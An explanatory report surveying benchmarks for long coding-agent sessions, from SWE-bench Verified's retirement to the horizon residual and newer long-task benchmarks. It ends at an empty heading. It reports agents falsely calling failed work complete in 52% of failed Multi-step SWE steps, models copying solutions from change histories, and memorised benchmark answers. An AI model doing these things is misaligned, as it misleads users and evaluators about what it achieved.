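# Why long coding-agent sessions have no standard benchmark, and what a usable one would need

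## Coding agents, sessions and the parts of a benchmark

A coding agent is a language model that reads files, runs commands and edits code in a loop until it stops or runs out of budget. Such agents now work for hours on whole software projects, and the companies that sell them, the firms that buy them and the groups that evaluate them all want to know how well they do it. The usual way to measure this is a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a fixed scoring method, so that different agents can be compared. Nearly everyone once used the same benchmark for fixing single bugs, but none of the many benchmarks for work that takes hours is as widely used.

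### The agent loop

A language model only takes in text and produces text. The harness is the software around the model that supplies tools, prompts, memory and the loop. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes one harness, OpenAI's Codex CLI, step by step. The harness first assembles a prompt from standing instructions, a list of available tools (such as a shell for running commands), a description of the working folder and the user's request. The model then either writes a message to the user, which ends the turn, or requests a tool call, such as a command that lists the files in a folder. If it requests a tool call, the harness runs the command, adds the output to the end of the prompt and sends the whole prompt back to the model. This repeats until the model writes a message with no tool call.

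In an invented example, a developer asks an agent to make a small invoicing program store all its times in UTC instead of local time. The agent searches for every place where the program reads the clock, opens the files it finds, edits a dozen of them and runs the tests. Two tests fail. One fails because of a real mistake, which the agent fixes. The other fails because its test data assumes that clocks go forward in March. The agent first tries to fix this in the program, but that breaks three more tests, so it undoes the change and corrects the test data instead. Then it moves on to the monthly reports. The session includes everything from the first instruction to the final state of the code.

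Suppose each tool call in that session adds 3,000 tokens to the history, a token being the unit of text that a model reads or writes. After 50 calls, the history holds 150,000 tokens. Because the harness resends the whole history each time, the model has taken in 3,000 × (1 + 2 + … + 50) tokens, or about 3.8 million. This total grows with the square of the number of calls. Providers can reuse earlier computation for the unchanged part of the prompt, and Bolin explains that the computation needed to run the model then grows only in proportion to length. Raw token counts are still high. *SWE-Marathon* (Desai, Hu and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of 20 project-sized tasks, reports an average of 27.2 million tokens per attempt, including reused tokens.

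The history cannot grow forever because every model has a context window, which limits the number of tokens in a single call, counting input and output together. When the history passes some threshold below that limit, the harness compacts it by replacing the old history with a much shorter stand-in, and the agent continues from there. In early versions of Codex CLI, the user had to start compaction manually, and the stand-in was a written summary. Codex now compacts the history automatically.

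Compaction loses information. In the invoicing session, the summary might record that the tests pass and that the reports remain, but omit the failed attempt to fix the March problem in the program. If the same problem then turns up in the reports, the agent may well repeat its mistake. OpenAI acknowledged in its September 2026 model announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, that each compaction can drop details about why a fix failed, and offered an experimental alternative in which the model keeps notes from one context window to the next and can search earlier windows. The size of the window can also depend on the harness. Desai and colleagues noted that GPT-5.5 had 400,000 tokens in Codex CLI and a million in Terminus 2, an open-source harness. A session that outgrows one window therefore tests the harness's memory as well as the model, whereas a bug fix that ends after twenty calls may never use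 that memory.

### Six parts

To turn the invoicing job into a benchmark task, somebody has to settle several things. The task itself consists of the wording of the request and the program's starting state. The environment is the machine the agent works on, including its installed software and any internet access, which might let the agent find somebody else's solution. The budget limits the tokens, steps, hours or money the agent may use. A run is one scored attempt by one agent at one task, and the grader decides its score. For the invoicing program, the grader might be a set of hidden tests, which the agent cannot see while it works, or an engineer who reads the code.

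The remaining two parts get less attention. A score needs a reference point that gives it meaning outside the benchmark, such as a known correct solution, which proves that the job is possible, or the time a skilled programmer needs to do it. A benchmark also needs a rule for combining many runs into one number. The most common is pass@1, the share of single runs that the grader accepts, but a designer could also average partial credit or measure how far an agent gets before its first failure.

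The choice of scoring rule alone can change a result substantially. *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) gave partial credit between 0 and 1 on each of 46 tasks. In the same set of runs, reported in the October 2026 version, the best model, Grok 4.5, solved 28.3% of the tasks if a score of at least 0.95 counts as solved, and 19.6% if only 1.0 does.

### SWE-bench Verified as a standard

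In this report, a benchmark is a standard when developers, buyers and evaluators all report and accept it. A company announcing a score, a customer comparing two products and an outside tester checking the claim must all mean the same thing by the number. A standard doesn't require a committee or a perfect test.

Coding benchmarks have set larger tasks as models have become more capable. In HumanEval, an early benchmark, the model wrote a single function from a description, with no project to search and no commands to run. SWE-bench, from 2023, moved on to single issues, the bug reports and requests that people file against open-source projects on the code-hosting site GitHub. Terminal-Bench added many other kinds of task that an agent can complete from a command line. Runs also got longer, with Desai and colleagues counting a median of 187 steps on SWE-bench and 824 on Terminal-Bench, though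 they add that top agents finish most Terminal-Bench tasks within an hour. But on both benchmarks the agent still gets one self-contained problem and is never asked to build further on its own answer, as Sobal, Yang and colleagues (2026) point out in *StaminaBench*.

SWE-bench Verified, a cleaned-up version of SWE-bench, became the standard benchmark. OpenAI described how both worked in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026). Each problem starts from an issue that maintainers had already resolved in one of 12 Python projects. The agent receives the issue text and the code from before the fix. The grader then runs two groups of hidden tests, and the agent's code must pass all of them. The first group fails on the old code and should pass once the bug is fixed. The second group passes both before and after a correct fix, and catches damage to the rest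 of the program.

Many of the original SWE-bench problems were faulty. Some tests rejected correct fixes, some issue texts were ambiguous but their tests accepted only one reading, and some tests failed on certain machines for reasons unrelated to the fix. In 2024 OpenAI had software engineers review 1,699 problems, with three reviewers per problem, and kept 500 as SWE-bench Verified. Its headline score was the share of problems solved.

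SWE-bench Verified had most of the features of a standard. OpenAI called it a standard metric in the release of leading models and used it in its Preparedness Framework, the company's scheme for tracking risky capabilities. In June 2026, Sobal and colleagues still described SWE-bench and its verified subset as the "de facto standard" for coding agents. Evaluators outside the AI labs also ran it. There is less evidence that buyers relied on it, although the trade press included it in comparison tables.

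Groups that reported scores on the benchmark did not all run it the same way. The research group Epoch AI explains on its page *SWE-bench Verified* that it scores models on 484 of the 500 problems because the other 16 do not run reliably on its machines. OpenAI used 477 for GPT-5, and Anthropic used 489 for Claude Sonnet 3.7. These omissions hardly matter; for GPT-5 Mini, leaving out Epoch's 16 would shift the score by a tenth of a point. The harness mattered more. Scores rose significantly when Epoch AI rebuilt its harness, environments and token limits in February 2026.

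Epoch AI also had to choose its own budget, and it allowed 2 million tokens of new text per problem, plus 20 million of reused history. Hardly any runs reached either limit, except when an agent occasionally got stuck in a loop. The tasks were short enough that a tester could set a generous budget and not have to revisit it, which is a large part of why the standard worked.

### Why OpenAI gave it up

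In February 2026 OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores and urged other developers to do the same. The best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and the company wanted to know whether the models or the test caused the remaining failures. It had at least six experienced engineers review each of the 138 problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs, and they found serious faults in 59.4% of those problems.

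The largest group of faults, 35.5% of the audited problems, came from tests that require details missing from the issue. In one problem from pylint, a tool that checks Python code, the tests import a function named `get_annotation`. The issue does not contain that name, so an agent that solves the problem with a differently named function fails before any test runs. In another 18.8%, the tests check for extra behaviour that nobody requested. One task from the mathematics library SymPy describes a single bug, but its tests come from a change that fixed three, and models often fixed the described bug but failed the tests for the other two.

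The other complaint was that models had already been trained on the answers, because the 12 projects are public and developers train models on public code. OpenAI first noticed this in its own GPT-5.2, which solved 31 problems that the company had thought almost impossible. One of them came from the web framework Django. Its hidden tests needed a parameter that the issue did not clearly call for, but the model's written reasoning mentioned that parameter and roughly which Django version introduced it.

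OpenAI then had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview about every problem, over 15 rounds. Each of the three reproduced the human fix, or exact wording from the problem, for at least some tasks. GPT-5 could see the answers while it asked, so it could have given them away, but OpenAI used another model to check that it had not. The published evidence consists of examples, so it does not show how much of the benchmark the models remembered.

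The 59.4% applies only to a set of problems picked for being hard. It comes to about 82 problems, or 16% of the full 500. An agent that solved all the other problems and none of these would score about 84%, roughly three points above the best result at the time.

Scores then rose well past 84%. A June 2026 table in R&D World (2026), compiled from the developers' own documents, lists Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 at 95.5%. If Anthropic ran the same 500 problems with the same tests, the model failed only 22 or 23, so it passed around 60 of those that OpenAI's reviewers had judged extremely difficult or impossible. It may have remembered them or become good at guessing what the projects' maintainers would write, or the reviewers may have been too strict. Nobody can tell from the score which explanation is right, and the answer would matter a great deal to a buyer. The same table has no score for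 OpenAI's GPT-5.5. One leading developer was still reporting scores and another had stopped, so by then the benchmark was no longer a standard in the sense above.

OpenAI had recommended a successor, SWE-bench Pro, with longer tasks from a wider set of projects. In July 2026, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimated that about 30% of its tasks were broken too, and OpenAI withdrew the recommendation after about five months. The best pass rate on the 731 public tasks had meanwhile risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. An independent audit, described on the forum LessWrong in the discussion of *SWE-bench Pro is even worse*, found much the same faults but put the share of unsolvable tasks lower, at 15% to 24%. The testing company Artificial Analysis had already dropped SWE-bench Pro from its rankings because some models copied solutions from the projects' change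 histories, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*.

### Many benchmarks, no standard

No benchmark has replaced SWE-bench as the standard. When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, its coding table contained no version of SWE-bench. The table listed Terminal-Bench 4.0, DeepSWE v1.1, two scores from FrontierCode 1.1, an index from Artificial Analysis and an internal test of database migrations that nobody outside the company can run. The gap between models varies widely across these benchmarks. Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash scores 19.1% against 57.9% for GPT-6 Astra on Terminal-Bench 4.0, but 73.8% against 74.1% on DeepSWE v1.1. A buyer could conclude from the same table that the two models are equal or far apart. The benchmarks also change quickly. Two months later, when OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, the FrontierCode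 comparison used version 2.0 (Rojas, 2026, *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models*).

For long sessions there is even less common ground. Many benchmarks for them appeared in 2026, and SWE-Marathon, Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench and StaminaBench are enough to show the difficulty. They come closest on the environment, since all three run the agent in a sealed-off container and the first two share a task format called Harbor, though they fill those containers with quite different software. On the other five parts they go separate ways:

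- The task in SWE-Marathon is typically to build or port a whole program. In Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench it is often to repair a deliberately broken project, and in StaminaBench to write a small server and then carry out 100 change requests.
- The budget is 2 to 10 hours in SWE-Marathon and 90 minutes in Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench. StaminaBench limits the number of retries after a failed test.
- The grader may demand that everything works, give partial credit for subtasks, or test the server again after every request.
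- As a reference point, SWE-Marathon has human-written solutions and estimates of 40 to 400 hours of expert work, which nobody measured. Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench has a model solution for each task, and StaminaBench a specification that a program generates.
- The combined score is a share of accepted runs, a share of tasks above a threshold, or a number of requests survived.

Desai and colleagues reported in June 2026 that every agent in their trial, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, solved fewer than 30% of the SWE-Marathon tasks. In October, Li and colleagues reported 28.3% for Grok 4.5. These similar figures come from different tasks, with different time limits and definitions of success. Neither can be converted into the result of Sobal and colleagues, whose seven open-weight models all failed within the first five or six requests when they got no feedback from the tests.

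## What makes a session long

SWE-Marathon's tasks take an expert many hours, while StaminaBench's involve many change requests. A task can be long by one measure but not the other, so anyone testing whether agents get worse in longer sessions has to choose a measure of length first.

### Six meanings of length

*Benchmarking the Residual* (Peng, Lyu and colleagues, 2026), a position paper from Tencent, contrasts two coding jobs. In the first, an agent makes a hundred independent renames. In the second, it changes a database schema (the definition of the tables), then the code that stores the data, then the interface for other programs, and finally the client that people use. The first job has 25 times as many steps, but the agent can do them in any order, and a mistake in one doesn't affect the others, whereas a mistake in the schema can spoil every step after it.

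| What is counted | 100 independent renames | Schema-to-client migration |
|---|---|---|
| Actions required | 1 (with a script) to 100 | Dozens |
| Milestones that a grader can check separately | 100 | 4 |
| Dependency depth | 1 | 4 |
| Duration of the run | Minutes | An hour or more |
| Visible history | Short with a script, long without | Long |
| Human time | An afternoon | Several days |

The milestones and depths follow from the descriptions of the two jobs. The other entries are rough guesses for a program of moderate size.

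*The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (Wang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) measures a task's length by the fewest effective actions that would complete it. Buying wireless headphones for under $200 on a website takes eight, from the search to the checkout. By this definition, an agent that spends 50 actions failing at something simple has not done a long task. A drawback is that the measure requires knowing the best possible solution. In programming, the count also depends heavily on the tools, because one shell command can change hundreds of files.

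The duration of a run depends on the harness as well as the task. *SWE-Milestone* (Deng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gave GPT-5.3-Codex the same work in two harnesses. The model averaged 8.2 hours per project in Codex CLI and 18.8 hours in OpenHands, an open-source harness that let it retry extensively. It scored slightly lower in OpenHands, but longer runs are not necessarily worse. In *Multi-step SWE* (Zeng, Liu and Lin, 2026), passing and failing sessions by the same model on the same request lasted about equally long. The length of the visible history, meaning the earlier text still in the context window, also depends only loosely on the task, because compaction can shrink it at any time.

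Human time depends on the task rather than the agent. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, measures task length this way but adds a condition. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* treats a thousand separate one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, not a 1,000-hour task, because many people could easily divide them up. A typical long task would be debugging a complex system in which each fix reveals a problem that makes sense only to someone who knows what has already failed. By this rule, the hundred renames are one short task done a hundred times. The rule does not distinguish degrees of dependence, though, so a task with four successive stages is as long as one with forty if both take a person the same time.

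Peng and colleagues therefore want benchmarks to report two numbers for every task. Work exposure is the number of required stages that a grader can check separately, and dependency depth is the number of stages in the longest chain where each stage builds on the one before. Both numbers depend on how the work is divided. Deng and colleagues compared two divisions of the same release of scikit-learn, a machine-learning library. A human annotator grouped changes by what the developers were trying to achieve and produced 14 milestones with 19 dependencies. An automatic pipeline looked at which code built on which and produced 12 milestones with 14 dependencies, leaving out 172 of the 373 changes. A benchmark that reports depth should also publish how it divided the work.

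### Why success falls with length

Peng and colleagues separate three explanations for lower success on longer tasks. Errors may compound because more stages have to go right, even though none is harder. The stages themselves may be harder, since large jobs tend to include vaguer and more specialised work. Or the history may hurt performance, for instance when a long transcript distracts the model or when the agent has to work around code it broke earlier. Each explanation needs its own control. A tester can check for compounding by measuring each stage's success rate separately and multiplying the rates. Ruling out harder stages requires comparing tasks whose stages are equally difficult, and studying the effect of history requires rerunning the same task with the history reset, compressed or repaired.

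Compounding failures alone can make success rates fall steeply as tasks get longer. An agent that passes 99% of stages will complete a job of 100 such stages only 37% of the time. Ord (2025) proposed in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* that agents have a constant chance of failing for each minute a task would take a human. Doubling the length of a task would then square the chance of success, so an agent that completes 50% of one-day tasks would complete 25% of two-day tasks.

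Ord has since changed his mind, concluding in 2026 that the failure rate falls as a task goes on. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, quotes this conclusion and argues that curves of success against length cannot support it either. Suppose an agent has a 90% chance of getting through each hour of an easy task and a 10% chance of getting through each hour of a hard one, and half of all tasks are easy. It then completes 50% of one-hour tasks and 41% of two-hour tasks, instead of the 25% predicted by squaring the one-hour rate. The failure rate appears to fall, although it is constant within each task. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of research on long-running agents, also treats independent compounding as a useful null model, not a confirmed law, partly because failures cluster at particular stages of a run.

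Zhao also ran four experiments on an artificial task with two open models. Each compared a task with a version that had twice as many steps, measuring accuracy only on the first steps, which both versions shared. Accuracy was lower in the longer version every time. The longer lists in the prompt seemed to account for the largest part of the effect. A step can therefore become harder because it belongs to a larger task, even before the agent has built up a long history.

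### The horizon residual

To find out how much of a decline compounding explains, Peng and colleagues start by dividing the task into stages, each with a condition that a grader can check. Let q₁ be the agent's chance of passing stage 1, q₂ its chance of passing stage 2 from a prepared checkpoint at which stage 1 is complete, and so on. The chance of passing every stage in a row always equals the chance of passing stage 1, times the chance of passing stage 2 given success on stage 1, and so on to the end. This holds whether or not the stages are independent. The assumption comes in when the checkpoint results stand in for the agent's chances during one continuous run. That gives the product baseline:

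P(expected) = q₁ × q₂ × … × qₙ

The horizon residual compares this with P(observed), the share of continuous runs that complete the whole task:

horizon residual = ln(P(expected) / P(observed))

The logarithm is natural, so the unit is the nat. A residual of zero means performance on the separate stages predicted the full result. A positive residual means the agent did worse in the continuous run than predicted, and a negative one means it did better, perhaps because it found and repaired an earlier mistake.

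In the paper's example, an agent has to make four independent repairs and succeeds at each one 80% of the time when it is attempted separately. Its expected success rate on all four is therefore 0.8⁴, or 0.41. If the agent completes the set in only 10% of continuous runs, the residual is ln(0.41/0.10) = 1.41 nats, a shortfall by a factor of about four. Compounding accounts for the fall from 80% to 41%, so the long session can explain at most the further fall to 10%.

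If the grader also checks each stage during the continuous runs, the residual splits into one term per stage. Terms of 0.2, 0.5, 0.6 and 0.1 would mean that the third repair had the largest proportional drop in success rate, from 80% to about 44%. The cause may still lie in an earlier stage, since the second repair might have passed its tests but left a half-changed function that only the third repair uses.

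The residual also doesn't show what caused it. A cluttered transcript, damaged code, a forgotten goal or a skipped check could each produce 1.41 nats. To tell them apart, an experimenter has to change one thing at a time, for example by clearing the history while leaving the code as it is. Correlations are not enough to identify the cause. In SWE-Marathon, none of the 71 runs in which the harness compacted the history passed, compared with 8.9% of the others. Compaction may have caused those failures, but Peng and colleagues point out that the runs may already have been failing.

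If a checkpoint starts an agent at a stage called "update the API", the agent learns that the API needs updating, which it would otherwise have had to work out. The separate runs may also get a larger total budget than the continuous run. Two reasonable sets of checkpoints could produce residuals with opposite signs, in which case Peng and colleagues would draw no conclusion.

The measurement also needs many runs. With 50 runs of each repair and 50 of the full task, the paper's approximate variance formula gives a 95% range of about 0.5 to 2.3 nats in the example. That corresponds to a shortfall by a factor of 1.7 to 10. About 90% of the variance comes from the full runs, which are also the expensive ones. Peng and colleagues have not yet measured a residual on a real benchmark.

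### Agents building on their own code

Some benchmarks already make part of this comparison. *ChainSWE* (Jin, Tung and colleagues, 2026) arranges 304 real bugs from the SWE-bench family of benchmarks into 100 chains, covering 54 Python projects. Each chain has three to five bugs from one project, in their original order, with fixes that touch overlapping code. In the "oracle" mode, the agent starts each bug from code that already contains the maintainers' fixes for the earlier ones. In the sequential mode, it starts from the code it left after the previous bug, with a fresh conversation. A variant of the sequential mode keeps the conversation as well.

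The July 2026 results cover seven models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, in one harness with three ways of managing context. On average, the agents fixed 58.9% of bugs when they started from correct code and 36.5% when they worked on top of their own earlier changes. Keeping the conversation made little difference, with 36.9% fixed. Both modes use the same bugs, so bug difficulty cannot explain the gap. Starting from correct code, GPT-5.5 fixed 61% of the first bugs in a chain, 70% of the second and 76% of the third. On top of its own changes, it fixed 63% of the first, 41% of the second and 28% of the third.

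In the harness's plain configuration, agents in sequential mode failed to fix 663 later bugs, 318 of which the same model had fixed when it started from correct code. Some of the 318 may be due to chance, since an agent that fixes a bug half the time can easily pass in one mode and fail in the other. Where the researchers could trace the problem to a single file, the earlier fix had changed too little about nine times as often as it had changed too much. In one chain from the medical-imaging library MONAI, the maintainers' fix covered five files, but the agent edited only the two that the issue named, and a later test failed as a result. Jin and colleagues concede that some early issues give no indication of what later tests will require.

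The share of whole chains completed fell much less, from 20.0% to 17.0%. Jin and colleagues consider this figure less informative, because one missed bug fails the whole chain, but it allows a rough estimate of the horizon residual. In oracle mode, the agent attempts each bug in a chain from a clean checkpoint, so the share of chains in which it fixes every bug estimates the product baseline. The residual is then ln(0.200/0.170), or about 0.16 nats. This small residual suggests that most of the drop per bug occurs in chains where the agent has already missed a bug, and that an agent whose early fixes pass continues nearly as well as it would from the maintainers' code. But nearly all the chains have only three bugs. If the same loss per handover continued over fifty bugs, it would total about 4 nats and cut the success rate by a factor of more than fifty.

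Multi-step SWE, from November 2026, has longer chains, with 5 to 15 requests and several hours allowed for each. Across nine models, agents passed 70.2% of the steps that followed a pass and 14.1% of those that followed a failure. Better models and easier tasks also produce runs of passes, so the earlier failure may not explain the whole difference. The strongest model, Claude Opus 5.5, passed 56.8% of the steps but completed only 18.5% of the tasks. Zeng and colleagues leave the comparison with isolated steps to future work, so it is not yet clear how much earlier failures contribute to later ones.

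SWE-Milestone, from March 2026, compares continuous work on a project with isolated attempts at each part of it. Deng and colleagues turned part of the history of seven open-source projects, in five programming languages, into 98 milestones with 109 dependencies. A milestone is a group of related changes, averaging 570 lines. The agent receives a written specification for each one, and submitting a milestone unlocks those that depend on it. Twelve models from the Claude, GPT, Gemini, Kimi and MiniMax families worked through the projects continuously in four harnesses. The best score was 38.03%, for Claude Opus 4.6 in OpenHands, whereas scores exceeded 80% when agents attempted each milestone on its own, starting from the correct code. On scikit-learn, Claude Sonnet 4.6 fell from 93.2% on isolated milestones to 21.1% in continuous work. Agents working continuously kept adding features at a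 nearly steady rate, but the damage to existing features accumulated.

The 80% and 38% are scores, not success rates. The score for a milestone is the harmonic mean of the share of required new tests that pass and a measure of how little the agent breaks. An agent that passed all 17 new tests of an average milestone but broke 100 of the roughly 6,200 old ones would score about 26%. No configuration fully completed more than 13.37% of the milestones, yet a summary on the conference page for *EvoClaw*, the benchmark's earlier name, describes the 80% as tasks solved. Because these scores are not probabilities, multiplying them would not give a product baseline.

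The 80% is also partly due to how Deng and colleagues prepared the specifications. They had a strong agent attempt each milestone separately, added missing information that had caused failures, and repeated this until leading models typically reached 80% to 90%. Jin and colleagues similarly kept only chains in which the model Qwen3.7-Max could fix more than half the bugs when starting from correct code. Both choices make the effect of continuity easier to see, but they also mean that the results do not estimate how often an agent would succeed on work taken at random from a real project.

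### Deployment and diagnostic benchmarks

Peng and colleagues distinguish deployment benchmarks, which measure whether the complete system succeeds under realistic conditions, from diagnostic benchmarks, which test why it fails. A deployment benchmark should use tasks that resemble the buyer's own work, including both easy and hard parts, and nobody should repair the agent's code partway through. A diagnostic benchmark depends on such repairs, and on checkpoints that reveal part of the plan. It also needs moderately difficult tasks, because an agent that fails every stage fails in every condition, so comparing the conditions can't show why.

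A single score cannot serve both purposes. An agent that completes all four repairs 10% of the time may manage each one 80% of the time on its own but perform worse in long sessions. It may also manage each one only 56% of the time and perform just as well in long sessions, since 0.56⁴ is about 0.10. A buyer can treat these agents alike, but a developer would work on memory and checking in the first case and on basic debugging in the second. The residual, in turn, leaves out differences that matter to a buyer. It is 0.69 nats both for an agent that should succeed 90% of the time and manages 45%, and for one that should succeed 2% of the time and manages 1%. A buyer might well use the first under supervision but would have no use for the second.

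## How current benchmarks build long tasks

A designer who sets a task that takes hours needs to find enough work and know what a correct result looks like. Inventing both takes a lot of effort, so most designers start from existing software. They have the agent rebuild a program, repeat an upgrade that a project once went through, or carry out a series of requests on code it wrote earlier. One company has instead licensed private code from other firms. Nearly all the headline scores measure the complete job, as in the deployment benchmarks that Peng and colleagues describe.

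### Building or rebuilding a whole program

Eleven contributors wrote the 20 tasks of SWE-Marathon, choosing systems they already knew. Eight tasks copy or port a software library, five clone a product such as Excel or Slack, five are machine-learning jobs and two are optimisation problems. In one task, the agent has to write a Java language server (the program that gives a code editor features such as autocompletion) in Rust. The agent gets a description of the required outcome, a container with the starting files and, in most tasks, tests it can run as often as it likes. The score comes from stricter hidden tests. For the language server, these compare its answers with those of an existing server in 68,186 cases.

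For the June 2026 result of under 30%, Desai and colleagues ran each of 13 combinations of model and harness five times on every task. The longest run used 877 million tokens, about 32 times the average. Many runs failed because the agent checked its work poorly, declared the job infeasible or stopped too early.

The scores are low partly because difficulty was one of the criteria for choosing the tasks, so an agent that passes under 30% of these runs might do much better on the programs a company would ask it to build. Desai and colleagues tried each candidate task on leading agents, typically three times, and read the logs to see whether the agent or the task was at fault, which makes the failures more credible. The tasks also end with the first version of the program. Nobody uses it, changes their mind about what it should do or has to maintain it.

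Epoch AI's *MirrorCode* contains 25 existing command-line programs, from Unix utilities to interpreters, which the agent has to rebuild without seeing their source code. The agent can run the original on any input, read its documentation and use some example tests, but it has no internet access. A task counts as solved only if the new version produces exactly the same output as the original in every test. Epoch AI hides an average of 34% of the tests so that an agent can't pass by storing the expected answers.

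One of the 25 programs is gotree, a bioinformatics toolkit with about 16,000 lines of code and more than 40 commands. Claude Opus 4.7 rebuilt it in 14 hours for $251. Epoch AI, which developed the benchmark with METR, believes an engineer without AI would need between 2 and 17 weeks. The best versions passed 2,000 of the 2,001 tests and failed one for a rarely used command that edits dates. Epoch AI calls the result near-perfect, but gotree counts as unsolved under the benchmark's rule.

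Claude Opus 4.7 led at launch with 56%, according to The Decoder's *An AI model programmed nonstop for 19 days*. In July 2026 the newsletter Import AI (2026) quoted the benchmark's paper as reporting at least one perfect run for 17 of the 25 programs and a run above 99% for four more. No model had come close to rebuilding the remaining four, and the newsletter questioned whether the benchmark was a little too easy. Epoch AI's leaderboard uses a harder version, which omits the small programs and has the agent write each of the other 15 in two languages, usually Go and the much rarer Ada. Epoch AI warns that the leaderboard's scores are not directly comparable with the paper's.

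MirrorCode removes most of the uncertainty about what to build, because the agent can run the original program to see how it handles an unusual input. Only the program's output is scored, so the agent gets no credit for writing code that other people could read or extend.

FrontierSWE covers a wider range of work. Its second version, from September 2026, has 34 tasks, up from 17 in April. Epoch AI's *FrontierSWE (v2)* gives examples including a reimplementation of the version-control program git in the language Zig, a system that decodes speech from brain recordings, and a weather-forecasting model. The agent has up to 20 hours per task. Each run is scored from 0 to 100%, and the headline score is the average over five runs of every task. An agent that half-finishes every task and one that completes half the tasks but makes no progress on the rest could both average 50%, though a buyer who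 needs finished programs would much prefer the second.

### Reproducing a version upgrade

Most maintenance work starts from a large program that other people wrote. *RoadmapBench* (Xu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) builds long tasks of this kind from 115 past upgrades between consecutive versions of 17 open-source projects. The projects span five programming languages and were chosen for their popularity, regular releases and good release notes. The agent gets the older version, without the later history, and a "roadmap" of the features that the newer version added. The roadmap specifies details such as function names, default values and error behaviour, but not how to implement the features. The reference solutions change a median of 3,700 lines across 51 files, and the agent has two hours.

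Suppose the invoicing program from the earlier example were a public project, and its developers had added credit notes, a second currency and three other features in version 3. The agent would start from version 2, with a roadmap that lists details such as the name of the function that issues a credit note and the error that function should raise for an unpaid invoice. Tests adapted from the developers' own would check each of the five features separately, and the agent would have to pass them all to resolve the task.

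In May 2026, Claude Opus 4.7 resolved 39.1% of the tasks, ahead of GPT-5.4 at 29.6%, with one run per task in the OpenHands harness. The weakest of the 13 models resolved 5.2%. Partial success was common, and Opus 4.7 earned an average of 69% of the credit available for individual features. If it passed each feature independently at that rate, it would complete only about 16% of tasks with five features (0.69⁵). This rough estimate ignores differences in feature weights, but it suggests that the failures were concentrated in certain tasks.

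SWE-EVO has a similar design on a smaller scale, with 48 upgrades of Python projects and solutions of about 610 lines. Xu and colleagues, whose benchmark competes with it, point out that its task descriptions come directly from release notes, without a separate check that they match the tests. An agent could fail because it chose a different function name than the tests expected, as in the pylint problem from SWE-bench Verified. RoadmapBench reduces this risk by telling the agent more, but this also removes some of the design work.

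Both benchmarks leave out the months in which developers decide what an upgrade should contain. The roadmap includes only features that shipped, so the agent never has to weigh features against each other or discover that users dislike one. Xu and colleagues also kept a task only if stronger and weaker models got different scores on it. This helps rank models, but it means 39.1% is not an estimate of the share of real upgrades an agent could complete.

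### Requests that build on earlier code

In an upgrade task, the agent starts from code written by experienced developers and stops after one release. Multi-step SWE, by Zeng and colleagues, is designed to test what happens when the agent has to continue from its own code. Its 69 chains contain 574 requests in total and come from material that already has an order, such as the successive versions of a standard or the release history of a project.

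In one chain, the agent writes an interpreter for version 5.1 of the programming language Lua, then updates it one version at a time to 5.5. The fourth request includes the instruction "Make it implement Lua 5.4 instead of the release it implements now." The agent also gets the new specification and usually some sample tests. Lua 5.3 introduced a separate type for whole numbers, which changes the results of some calculations, so the agent has to change behaviour that was correct one request earlier and leave the rest alone. Hidden tests check the program after every request. The agent has two to four hours for each request, or 10 to 60 hours for a whole chain.

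Claude Opus 5.5 reached 18.5% in November 2026, against 17.8% for Claude Fable 5.1, a difference well within the margin of error. Of the 69 chains, 38 were never completed by any model. Completion rates varied widely by kind of work. Fable 5.1 completed 45.8% of its runs on optimisation chains, where it had to speed up parts of an existing library, but only 1.3% on version upgrades like the Lua example. The overall 17.8% is therefore a poor guide for someone who wants faster cryptographic code or a new interpreter.

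Multi-step SWE sends the next request as if the previous one had succeeded, even when it failed. A customer would often notice that the program was broken and ask for a repair. The agents often had no reason to repair it unprompted, because in 52% of the failed steps their final report called the work complete and mentioned no failing check or missing feature. EvoCode-Bench, a smaller benchmark with 26 tasks of 5 to 15 rounds, also checks after each round that earlier requirements still hold, unless a later round has replaced them.

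StaminaBench generates its tasks instead of drawing them from existing projects. It uses a small web server that stores data such as users and orders, and each of the 100 requests combines five changes, such as renaming a field or adding a rule that submitting an order empties the shopping cart. A program applies the same changes to its own description of the server and generates tests from the updated description. Sobal and colleagues can therefore produce new tasks of any length without writing solutions or worrying that a model has seen the tasks before.

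A StaminaBench run ends at the first request that the agent can't get right. In June 2026, the best combination without test feedback was the model GLM-5 in the Mini-SWE harness, which passed 6.2 requests on average, counting the initial server. If its chance of success were the same for every request, that chance would be about 86%, a respectable score on a benchmark of separate tasks. To average 50 requests, it would need about 98%. When agents could see their test results and retry, they passed up to 12 times as many requests.

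Sobal and colleagues tested only open-weight models on StaminaBench, so their results don't show how far the leading Claude or GPT models would get. The benchmark's requests also lack a common purpose, so an agent often has nothing to anticipate. A real customer who asks for orders, then payments, then refunds is working towards a shop, and a good developer would plan for the refunds when designing the payments.

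*LoopsBench* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2026) lets the agent choose the order of the work. It divides 112 projects into small units that a grader can test separately, and records which units depend on which. One unit depends on another if, for instance, it calls a function introduced in the other. The median dependency depth is 6. Of the 112 tasks, 57 come from university programming courses, 29 from the histories of open-source projects and 26 from series of research papers that extend one another's methods. In a course task, the agent gets the skeleton code that students start from and the requirements for every unit at once, and has to work out a sensible order itself.

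A separate program regularly copies the agent's code and tests it. A unit counts only when everything it depends on also works, and the grader keeps running its tests afterwards to detect later damage. In the 2026 results, the best combination, Claude Opus 4.7 in Claude Code, completed 25.0% of the tasks when an outer loop made it continue after it stopped, and 17.0% without that loop. Li and colleagues exclude work in which a redesign replaces earlier requirements. The large share of course projects also favours clear requirements, because a teacher must be able to mark the result.

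### Private company code

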